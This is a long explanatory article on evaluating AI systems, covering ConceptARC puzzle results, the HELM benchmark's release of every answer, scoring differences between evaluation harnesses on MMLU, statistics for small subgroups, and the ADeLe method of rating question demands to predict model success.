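The second-place program is the one from the 2022 study, but the clear contrast in its results has disappeared. It averaged about 38% on the boundary concepts and 30% on top and bottom. Its best and worst results among these four were both on top and bottom, so the "top and bottom" average hid a large difference. A breakdown can still hide differences if its categories are too broad, and it may take a second test to discover this.

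Moskvichev and colleagues released the results for people and programs on all 480 test grids. But there were only 30 grids per concept, and these were not independent trials because each rule accounted for three of them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new tasks and made 100 for each concept, with ten test grids per task. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 81% of grids right on extending to a boundary and 69% on moving to one, compared with 66% and 67% on the two concepts about top and bottom, so boundaries were, if anything, slightly easier. It scored low on counting (33%), telling same from different (36%) and putting things in order (40%). The low counting score may be partly due to the presentation, since the model has to give the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

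With ten test grids per task, we can also see how consistently a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of all grids right. If it either grasped a task's rule completely or missed it completely, it would get all ten grids right on about 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on about 1% of tasks. It actually got all ten right on 23% of tasks and at least one right on 93%. So the model often grasped enough of a rule to solve some grids but failed on others that followed the same rule.

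### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show how the solver arrived at it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state the rule as well as draw the answer. They then judged by hand whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

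When the models read the grids as text, with a number standing for each colour, o3 got about 76% right, slightly more than the 73% people got on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one task the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude got the right answer with a different rule, which was to take the rarest colours, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. The code numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could change Claude's answer, even though a person would see essentially the same puzzle.

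When the models had to read the grids as images, accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts, whereas it had overstated it in text. With the same tools and settings, o3 got only 29% of grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. Both models had often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

A model may not have found its answer by using the rule it stated, though Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less secure, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and nobody had collected rules for their wrong answers. Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four team members separately labelled the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

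Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The overall accuracy and the share of each kind of rule hardly changed between runs, but the rule for a given grid fell into the same category on all three runs only a little over half the time. A single instance-level result may therefore change on a rerun even when the average does not. Beger and colleagues published all their data, including the rule labels, so other researchers can check the judgements.

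### The cancers that six radiologists found

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney and colleagues tested a Google system on mammograms from Britain and the United States. The British set was representative of screening, while the American set deliberately included more cancers than a normal screening population would. Compared with doctors' original readings, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points on the American mammograms and 1.2 on the British ones. Missed cancers fell by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. In a separate comparison on American cases, the system did better overall than six radiologists.

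The paper also showed a small, irregular cancer that the system found but all six radiologists missed, and a dense one that all six found but the system missed. Burnell and colleagues add that there were various cancers of the second kind, and that the researchers could not easily explain the system's errors.

For this comparison, the researchers only had to line up the system's result and the radiologists' results for each patient. They didn't have to choose a feature, as the breakdown of faces required. Suppose a system and a radiologist each find 80 of 100 cancers. Using both finds only 80 if they miss the same 20, but all 100 if their misses don't overlap. A hospital deciding whether to pair them needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and it can't tell from the overall scores, which are the same in both.

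However, two images show only that both kinds of disagreement occur. To judge how much a radiologist would add to the system, a reader needs to know how many cancers fall into each group and how many false alarms the radiologist and the system would each raise.

Other researchers soon complained that they could not examine the system. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued in a February 2020 preprint, *The importance of transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence research* (Haibe-Kains, 2020), that the lack of detailed methods and code undermined the study's scientific value. *Nature*, which had published the study, printed their comment that October as *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020). Its signatories included the statisticians Robert Tibshirani and Trevor Hastie. UHN, the Canadian hospital network where Haibe-Kains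 works, described the danger for patients in a statement. It warned that a model that works in one hospital or for one group may be unsuitable for another, and that if researchers cannot learn how the model works, the result could be clinical trials that should never have started.

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. They added details of their methods but did not release the full code. They argued that much of it dealt with Google's internal computing systems and would be of little use to outsiders. They were not free to share the American scans, but researchers could apply for access to the British ones.

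UHN lists sharing data, code and models as remedies. Three years later, Burnell and colleagues would ask for something slightly different, the results for each individual case. Here, that would have meant a file with the system's score, the six radiologists' decisions and the true diagnosis for each patient. Outsiders could have used it to count the disagreements without needing any scans or code. Explaining the missed cancers would still have required someone to look at the images.

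Researchers have since tested AI in working screening programmes. Sweden's MASAI trial, which used a different company's system, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%. Results published in 2026 showed that women in the AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds than women in the standard group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed tumours. In February 2025, the British government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women.

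Researchers are also studying how radiologists work with the software. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) describes a study with 22 accredited readers from two British centres, only one of whom had used AI before. A trial can show whether women are better off when a clinic adopts a system, which a file of test results cannot. But a trial's main result is an average over all the women who took part, so it does not show which kinds of tumour the system tends to miss.

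### What small groups can and cannot show

A group of 100 instances with a 10% error rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, by the formula in the first section. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points either way, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many instances.

This shortcut fails when a group is tiny or has hardly any errors. The ARC program solved 1 of 12 boundary tasks, and for that result the shortcut gives a range that starts below zero. An exact calculation puts the program's true success rate on boundary tasks between 0.2% and 38%. The program solved 4 of 14 top and bottom tasks, which gives an exact range of 8% to 58%. The two ranges overlap so much that the data cannot show which concept was harder.

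A perfect result in a small group is easy to misread too. In the South African portraits, IBM's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% when p is below roughly 3/n. With 27 women, even a product that gets one in ten wrong has about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

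Groups also shrink quickly when features are combined. If Buolamwini and Gebru had reported every combination of two sexes, six skin types and six countries, they would have had 72 groups averaging about 18 people. At a 10% error rate, the margin of error for a group of 18 is about 14 percentage points either way. They merged the skin types into two and reported four main groups, which lost some detail but gave figures that a reader could rely on.

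The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of groups. For 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it is 64%, as noted in the previous section. Correcting for the number of comparisons, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the error rate on the whole test is 10%, and an evaluator checks whether a group of 100 instances differs from it. With a single comparison, the group's error rate has to reach about 16% for the difference to be significant. With 20 comparisons and the simplest correction, which divides the 5% by 20, it has to reach about 19%. To detect a 6-point difference under the stricter rule, the evaluator would need a group of about 240 instances.

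Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. The evaluator ranks the differences from least to most likely to be chance. The first has to pass a threshold of 5%/20, the second 5%/19, and so on until one fails. Choosing features in advance helps more, because an evaluator who tests two features for good reasons has far less to correct for than one who tests 20 to see what turns up.

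Buolamwini and Gebru chose to compare results by skin type and sex before they collected any portraits. For Face++, the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was about 34 percentage points. That is more than 11 times its standard error, and it would remain statistically significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons.

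## HELM: a language-model benchmark that published every answer

Burnell and colleagues held up HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) as an example. Researchers at Stanford University launched the benchmark in November 2022. Search-engine researchers had been archiving instance-level results since the 1990s, in a series of competitions that Ellen Voorhees, one of Burnell's co-authors, ran for many years at NIST.

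### An archive of search results

The competitions are called the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC. Each year NIST gives every team the same documents and search topics. Each team's system ranks the documents for each topic, and the team sends NIST the full ranked lists, which together make up a "run". Human judges can't read the whole collection, so they judge the relevance of the documents near the top of the submitted lists and count the rest as irrelevant.

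NIST archives the runs, and organisations must sign an agreement to access them. TREC's rules are meant to stop people from publishing incomplete or inaccurate results that could embarrass participants and discourage them from taking part. Burnell and colleagues list a similar fear among the reasons AI researchers don't share results. NIST responded by keeping all the results but limiting what people may do with them.

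The archive let later researchers check whether search engines had improved. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, ran five publicly available search systems on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005 to give them a fixed standard for comparing the original runs from different years. They found no overall improvement in either the typical or the best runs. As Lin (2018) recounts, they also surveyed research papers from 1998 to 2008 and came to the same conclusion. They attributed much of the problem to researchers comparing new methods with weak old ones, which made progress look steady.

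Other researchers have used the archive to study the tests themselves. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) uses runs from several years, including 129 from 1999, to examine whether evaluators could manage with fewer than the usual 50 topics. This analysis requires each system's result on each topic.

Another worry was that old collections would be unfair to new systems, which might find relevant documents that no judge had read. For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), which Voorhees co-wrote, TREC judges read the unjudged documents that neural search systems had found in the 1999 collection. The vast majority were irrelevant, and adding the new judgements left the ranking of the systems practically unchanged.

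Software has proved harder to keep than its output. In 2015 TREC invited teams to link each run to the code that produced it. Teams submitted 79 such runs, but Voorhees, Rajput and Soboroff, in *Promoting Repeatability Through Open Runs*, called this first attempt unsuccessful.

### What HELM tested and released

HELM's developers divided the benchmark into "scenarios", each combining a task, a type of text and a language, for example summarising news articles in English. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes 16 core scenarios and 26 narrower ones on subjects such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation.

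For the core scenarios they measured up to seven things:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness to changes such as typos
- fairness, for example when the dialect changes
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

They managed 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core scenario and metric.

Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenarios in common. They raised the average to 96% and gave every model the same prompts with the same five worked examples.

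They also released every prompt and every answer. On HELM's website, a reader can open the individual questions behind a score and see the exact text each model received and its answer. Most published results at the time gave only the score, often without enough detail to reconstruct the prompt.

Recreating these results would be expensive. The tests took about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. Because the answers are published, anyone can read them without rerunning the tests. Liang and colleagues also warned that companies might withdraw some of the models, which would make it impossible to test those models again.

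The detailed results showed weaknesses even in the best models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but it got only 40.8% right on one part of the RAFT text-classification scenario, which involves deciding whether to include studies in a systematic review. Several other models got 97.5%. TNLG v2, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about books and film scripts, at 72.6%. When Liang and colleagues altered the text, for example by adding typos, its accuracy fell to 38.9%.

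The 97.5% may also be misleading. If nearly all the studies in the test had the same correct label, a model could get that score by giving the same answer every time. Readers can't rule this out from a table of scores, but they can check the models' answers in HELM's records.

HELM follows the article's third guideline, on releasing results, more closely than its second, on designing tests around specific capabilities. Many of its tasks came from existing datasets that researchers had grouped by format, such as question answering, so readers usually have to work out for themselves which mental skill a question tests.

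### How HELM ranked the models

Liang and colleagues declined to give each model one overall score. They thought no single way of combining the results would suit everyone, since a company putting a model on a phone cares more about efficiency than a researcher might. Still, they called single numbers "useful practical tools" and compared them to GDP and calorie counts. For each metric except efficiency, they published the share of head-to-head comparisons that each model won.

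This became HELM's ranking. As *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains, the mean win rate covers the 16 core scenarios, with about 65,000 examples in total. For one model, it is

mean win rate = average over scenarios of (other models beaten ÷ other models tested)

The win rate can combine scenarios that use different units, but it ignores margins, so beating another model by 0.1 points counts as much as beating it by 40. It also limits the effect of a very bad result in one scenario. With 16 scenarios, if a model drops from first place to last in one of them, its win rate falls by 6.25 percentage points. The model text-davinci-002 failed on only one part of one scenario and still won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy.

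A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the test. Suppose model A beats model B in two scenarios out of three. With no other models, A's mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Now suppose the evaluators add models C and D, and the results are as follows.

| Place | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B |
| Second | B | B | C |
| Third | C | C | D |
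| Fourth | D | D | A |

A still has 67%, because it beats all three rivals in two scenarios and none in the third. B now has 78%, because it beats two of three rivals in the first two scenarios and all three in the last. B has overtaken A even though neither model's answers have changed. A reader who dislikes this can use the instance-level results to calculate a different summary.

### What HELM publishes now

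HELM has since grown into a family of leaderboards, including HELM Lite, a version that is cheaper to run and has ten scenarios. Its test questions are public, which makes cheating possible. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on the test sets of all ten scenarios.

Another leaderboard covers only MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) publishes a score for each subject and all the prompts and answers. Mai and Liang built the leaderboard because developers were calculating their MMLU scores in different ways. Google, for example, compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% under a special prompting method with GPT-4's 86.4% under the usual method. Under the usual method, Gemini Ultra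 scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. When Mai and Liang tested 25 other models and versions, the scores they got differed from the developers' by up to 5 points.

A more recent leaderboard, for Arabic, ranks models by their mean score. A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models take part, so this ranking avoids the reversal in the example above. Arabic.AI LLM-X came first, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM.

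### One model with two scores

In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Users noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. In a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed a fault in how the leaderboard's software split text into the pieces that a model reads.

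The leaderboard used an evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory. An evaluation harness is software that puts questions to a model and scores the answers. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares this harness with HELM and with the MMLU creators' code. All three used the same questions and showed the model five worked examples first.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
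|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The harness lowered the scores of the stronger models and raised that of the weakest, and it put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA 65B.

One of the questions is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is A, that it damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism. Option D is that it reduced global use of the dollar. The original code and HELM both start the prompt with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, but the EleutherAI harness omits this line. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the harness puts "Choices:" before the answers.

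The scoring rules differ more. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The original code compares the probabilities of only the letters A, B, C and D and selects the most likely. HELM has the model write its most likely next word and checks whether it is the right letter. The January 2023 version of the harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

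Some invented probabilities show how much this can matter. Suppose a model gives 40% to starting its reply with "The", 30% to A, 10% to D, and 5% each to B and C. Suppose also that once it has written a letter, it gives each word of that answer a probability of one half. The text of A has 12 words and the text of D has eight, so their full probabilities are

A: 0.3 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.00007

D: 0.1 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0004

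| Code | What it takes as the model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A, the likeliest of the four letters | 1 |
| HELM | "The", the likeliest next word | 0 |
| EleutherAI harness | D, the likeliest complete answer | 0 |

D wins under the harness's rule mainly because it is shorter. Evaluators can correct for length by averaging the words' log probabilities, which would make A win again in this example. So the same model with the same probabilities can get the question right or wrong depending on the software.

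In the table of real scores, HELM and the original code give LLaMA 65B almost the same result despite their different scoring rules, so the model probably seldom wrote something other than a letter. The harness's different result could then come from its scoring of complete answers, its prompt, or both. Hugging Face changed both at once, so its averages can't separate their effects. With the answers to each question, a researcher could check whether the harness's extra errors tended to be on questions where a wrong answer was shorter than the correct one.

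HELM's developers had already seen a similar effect. Meta's OPT model got 79.1% on a test of common sense when they scored each possible ending in its own prompt, and 30.2% when they listed all the endings together. Guessing would get about 25% on that test.

Programmers changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated its scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records in a shared database and notes the different setups beside them.

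Hugging Face later also published files of the models' answers to individual questions. In 2024 it replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones because models were doing so well on the old ones. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. When Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, it also stopped publishing new files.

### When a ranking is enough

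Someone who only wants to know which model is better may not need exact scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, has asked whether model rankings hold up better than scores. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are badly flawed but can be fixed, and he has studied why they drove progress anyway.

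In most of this section's cases, rankings held up well. The 1999 TREC collection ranked neural search systems almost identically with the old and the new judgements. Among the eight models Hugging Face tested, HELM and the EleutherAI harness agreed on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs, even though LLaMA 65B's score differed by 15 points. Mai and Liang tested 25 models. Excluding one pair that was tied in the developers' figures, HELM's tests put 284 of the 299 pairs in the same order as those figures.

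However, one of the three reversals that Hugging Face saw changed which model came first. On MMLU, 12 of the 15 reversals involved a model from Anthropic, the only developer whose models needed a different prompt. Claude 2.1 dropped from sixth place to eleventh. Random errors would matter less to a buyer than these, which worked against one company's products. The totals can't show whether HELM's prompt was unfair to those models or Anthropic's own figures were too high.

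There is also a statistical case for summaries, which Burnell helped to make. Two months after the *Science* article, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed HELM's scores for 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, where 1 would mean that scores on two tasks rise and fall together perfectly.

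They then used factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study human intelligence. It identifies a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. They found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word in a text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation between models. Three numbers per model could therefore largely replace the 27 scores, and the researchers suggested that future benchmarks could be much smaller.

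The evidence for exactly three abilities is weak. The comparative fit index, a common measure of how well a factor model fits the data, was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, and a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors. But 17 of the 29 language models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, so they were hardly independent cases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a later analysis by Ilić and Gignac settled on two factors with an acceptable fit, one of them related to every test.

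Whatever the number of factors, the correlations explain why an average can rank models well. Suppose that every pair of the 27 tasks had a correlation of exactly 0.56, and that all scores were on the same scale. The expected correlation between the models' averages on these tasks and their averages on 27 other tasks of the same kind would be

(27 × 0.56) / (1 + 26 × 0.56) ≈ 0.97

The quirks of individual tasks largely cancel out, so a new set of tasks would put the models in nearly the same order. But under the same assumptions, the correlation between one task and the average of the other 26 would be

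(0.56 × √26) / √(1 + 25 × 0.56) ≈ 0.74

Squaring this gives 0.54, so the average would leave about 46% of the variation on that task unexplained. For some real pairs of tasks, one score is almost useless for predicting the other. The correlation between TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BLiMP, a test of grammar, was −0.05.

Correlations between models also don't reveal failures that all the models share. If every model lost 30 points on questions in Polish, their order on those questions would stay the same, and so would every correlation. A buyer could still trust the ranking when choosing among the models, but would need the scores on the Polish questions to decide whether any of them is good enough to answer customers in Polish.

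The factor analysis used only one score per model for each task, which an ordinary table of results could have provided. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless credit HELM's public data with making their study possible and encourage other researchers to release theirs. Finding out why text-davinci-002 did so badly on systematic reviews would require its individual answers, which HELM also released.

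## ADeLe: rating what each question demands in order to predict success

With HELM's records, anyone can look up which questions a model got wrong. To predict how it will do on a new question, a researcher also needs to know what makes questions hard. For this reason, the second guideline in the *Science* article includes annotating each instance with its features. Five of the people who wrote the article had already tried this on 99 simple tasks, and three of those five later helped do it for 16,108 questions.

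### Sixty-eight agents in an arena

*Not a Number*, a 2022 paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues that the *Science* article cites, re-analysed the results of the Animal-AI Olympics. In this 2019 competition, programs called agents moved around a simulated 3D arena and tried to solve problems adapted from experiments on animals. The re-analysis covered the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent only had to reach a reward with nothing in the way.

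The researchers chose the features before looking for patterns in the results. They expected three to affect success: the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They expected two to make no difference: the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right. The competition data did not link these features to the results, so they coded them by hand from the task descriptions.

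Across all 68 agents, success had a correlation of −0.20 with the reward's distance and 0.02 with the side it was on. But one agent, Sparklemotion, could often get rewards on its left and not those on its right, which the overall correlation doesn't show. Another agent, Juohmaru, had about the same success rate as Sparklemotion. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of size and distance. Someone choosing between them would probably prefer Juohmaru, since its failures are easier to avoid.

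Burnell and colleagues then used three-quarters of the results to predict the rest. Guessing from each agent's overall success rate gave the wrong outcome 33.6% of the time. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple tests, was wrong 20.6% of the time when it used the three relevant features and the agent's identity.

The comparison overstates how useful the features were, because the baseline guessed at random in proportion to each agent's success rate. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, guessing this way is wrong 32% of the time, while always guessing "success" is wrong only 20%. Squared error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, avoids this problem. It fell from 17.6% to 15.4%, a much smaller improvement. All the results also came from the same 99 tasks, so the researchers had not tested predictions about a new kind of task.

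A year later, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) inferred a profile of abilities for each of 68 contestants, using a statistical model of how task features and abilities combine. But researchers had to build such models by hand for each kind of task, and a feature such as the distance to a reward doesn't help predict who can answer a chemistry question.

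### Rating one question on 18 scales

The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, March 2025) proposed features that apply to almost any question. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to the page of Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* programme, which helped to fund it. The preprint cites the *Science* article for the complaint that ordinary scores predict little about individual questions. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same prediction for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

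Some of the same researchers had published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature* in 2024. Zhou and colleagues cite its observation that models could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems yet fail at some basic arithmetic, and its finding that people got worse at predicting where models would succeed as the models became more capable. If people can't predict which questions a model will answer correctly, ratings that make this possible would be valuable.

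The new method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales, each from 0 (the question does not demand this at all) to 5 or above. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge. The other two cover difficulties that have little to do with ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared elsewhere, which matters because a model may have memorised a common question. "Volume" reflects how long the question would take a competent person. Ten easy additions demand the same arithmetic as one, but a model that is 98% accurate on each would get all ten right only 82% of the time. A separate number from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess.

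Each scale has a rubric, a written description of each level with three examples. In the rubric for attention, one example of level 2 is a question about who wrote the Queensberry Rules of boxing, with four possible answers. The same question with eight possible answers and an unnecessary opening sentence is an example of level 3, because there is more text to search.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the rating. Each time, the researchers gave it one rubric and one question and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. For a medical question about a 58-year-old man, the ratings were:

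| Level | What the question demands at this level |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know |
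| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. So this question needs graduate-level medicine, undergraduate-level natural science and middle-school mathematics. A comprehension level of 3 means the text is moderately complex and leaves some things implicit.

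### What a level means, and who checked the ratings

Zhou and colleagues want level 3 on one scale to be comparable to level 3 on another, so they also define the levels by how many people could answer. A question is at level *l* if, among 10^*l* people, there is at least a 95% chance that somebody gets it right. (The preprint says that *l* is the highest number for which this holds, but it must mean the lowest, since a larger group only makes a right answer more likely.) If a share *p* of people can answer, the condition is

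1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

For level 3 this works out at between about 0.3% and 3% of people, and for level 4 at between 0.03% and 0.3%.

That may be reasonable for graduate-level chemistry, but it doesn't fit some of the other scales. In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that fewer than one person in 300 could answer. Most children pass the test by the time they start school. Finding everyone who wears glasses in a photograph of 15 people is an example of level 3 for attention, though nearly any sighted adult could do it. Zhou and colleagues call the definition a rule of thumb, but with gaps this large, a 4 for social understanding and a 4 for physics are probably not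 comparable.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five co-authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three of them rating each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating. The researchers then measured agreement on an index that is 1 when ratings match exactly and 0 when they are as scattered as random picks. Agreement among the human raters before discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good.

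An index of 0.86 allows for more disagreement than it seems to. By the standard formula, two people who are always exactly one level apart on a six-level scale get 0.83. GPT-4o could have been a level off on four questions out of five and still have reached 0.86. Random errors of this size matter less in an average over thousands of questions than they do for any single question. The five raters had also helped to write the paper, so they were not outsiders. They admitted to gaps in their knowledge on the hardest questions and to giving some ratings, perhaps out of tiredness, that they could not explain afterwards.

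Zhou and colleagues reply that people are not a gold standard either, and that good predictions would be separate evidence for the ratings. They expect the ratings to improve as language models do. But if a better model rates the same questions differently, abilities measured with the new ratings will not be comparable to those measured with the old ones.

### Reading an ability off a curve

The researchers collected questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four small DeepSeek models. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right and OpenAI's o1 got 84%.

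To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural sciences, they group the questions by their level on that scale and calculate the share that the model got right at each level. They leave out questions rated higher on any other scale, because a wrong answer to one of those might be due to the other demand. The medical question above is rated 2 for identifying relevant information and 5 for applied sciences, so it counts only towards the measure of ability in applied sciences.

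Next they fit an S-shaped curve through the shares:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here *d* is the level of demand, *k* is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and *a*, called the model's ability, is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, the curve for natural sciences was based on 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3.

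Unlike average accuracy, this number does not change just because a test has more hard questions. Llama got 62% of those questions right. If the researchers repeated each level 5 question 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but the share it got right at level 5 would not change, and neither would its ability. This solves the problem with the printed and handwritten receipts, where the score depended on how many of each kind the test contained.

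A model's ability score can still depend on which questions are in the test. At level 5 the filter removes no questions, because no rating can be higher than 5. A chemistry question rated 5 for natural sciences may also be rated 5 for mathematics, and a model that fails it for lack of mathematics will get a lower ability score in natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on which demands occur together in their questions, and they would like more questions that make only a few demands.

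ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so the estimates can't change when a new model is added. The factor analysis of HELM's scores instead found three abilities by comparing models with one another, and adding a model to such a comparison could change the abilities it finds in the old ones. The *ADELE technical blog* on Lexin Zhou's website argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable, whereas the population of AI models keeps changing.

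The profiles show that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and on understanding other minds, though the last result is less certain because it is based on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on questions from new tests

A company deciding whether to give a model a certain job needs to predict its performance more than it needs a profile of its abilities. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to estimate from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording: a random forest using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and a smaller Llama model trained further to make the same prediction.

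They used AUROC to measure how well each predictor separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy, because every question then gets the same prediction.

The researchers tested the predictors on three kinds of questions. The first came from the same tasks as the training questions, the second from tasks that they had left out of the training, and the third from whole benchmarks that they had left out. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more:

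| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings were no better than the trained Llama at telling successes from failures on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. They also gave more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, the predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the ratings and 12.1 with the trained Llama.

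The ratings predict less well for reasoning models than the averages suggest. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 and the trained Llama 0.740. For o1, the two were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704, although the ratings still gave more accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a lack of very hard questions and to combinations of demands that their questions don't cover. More varied questions might fix both problems, but the team hasn't shown this yet.

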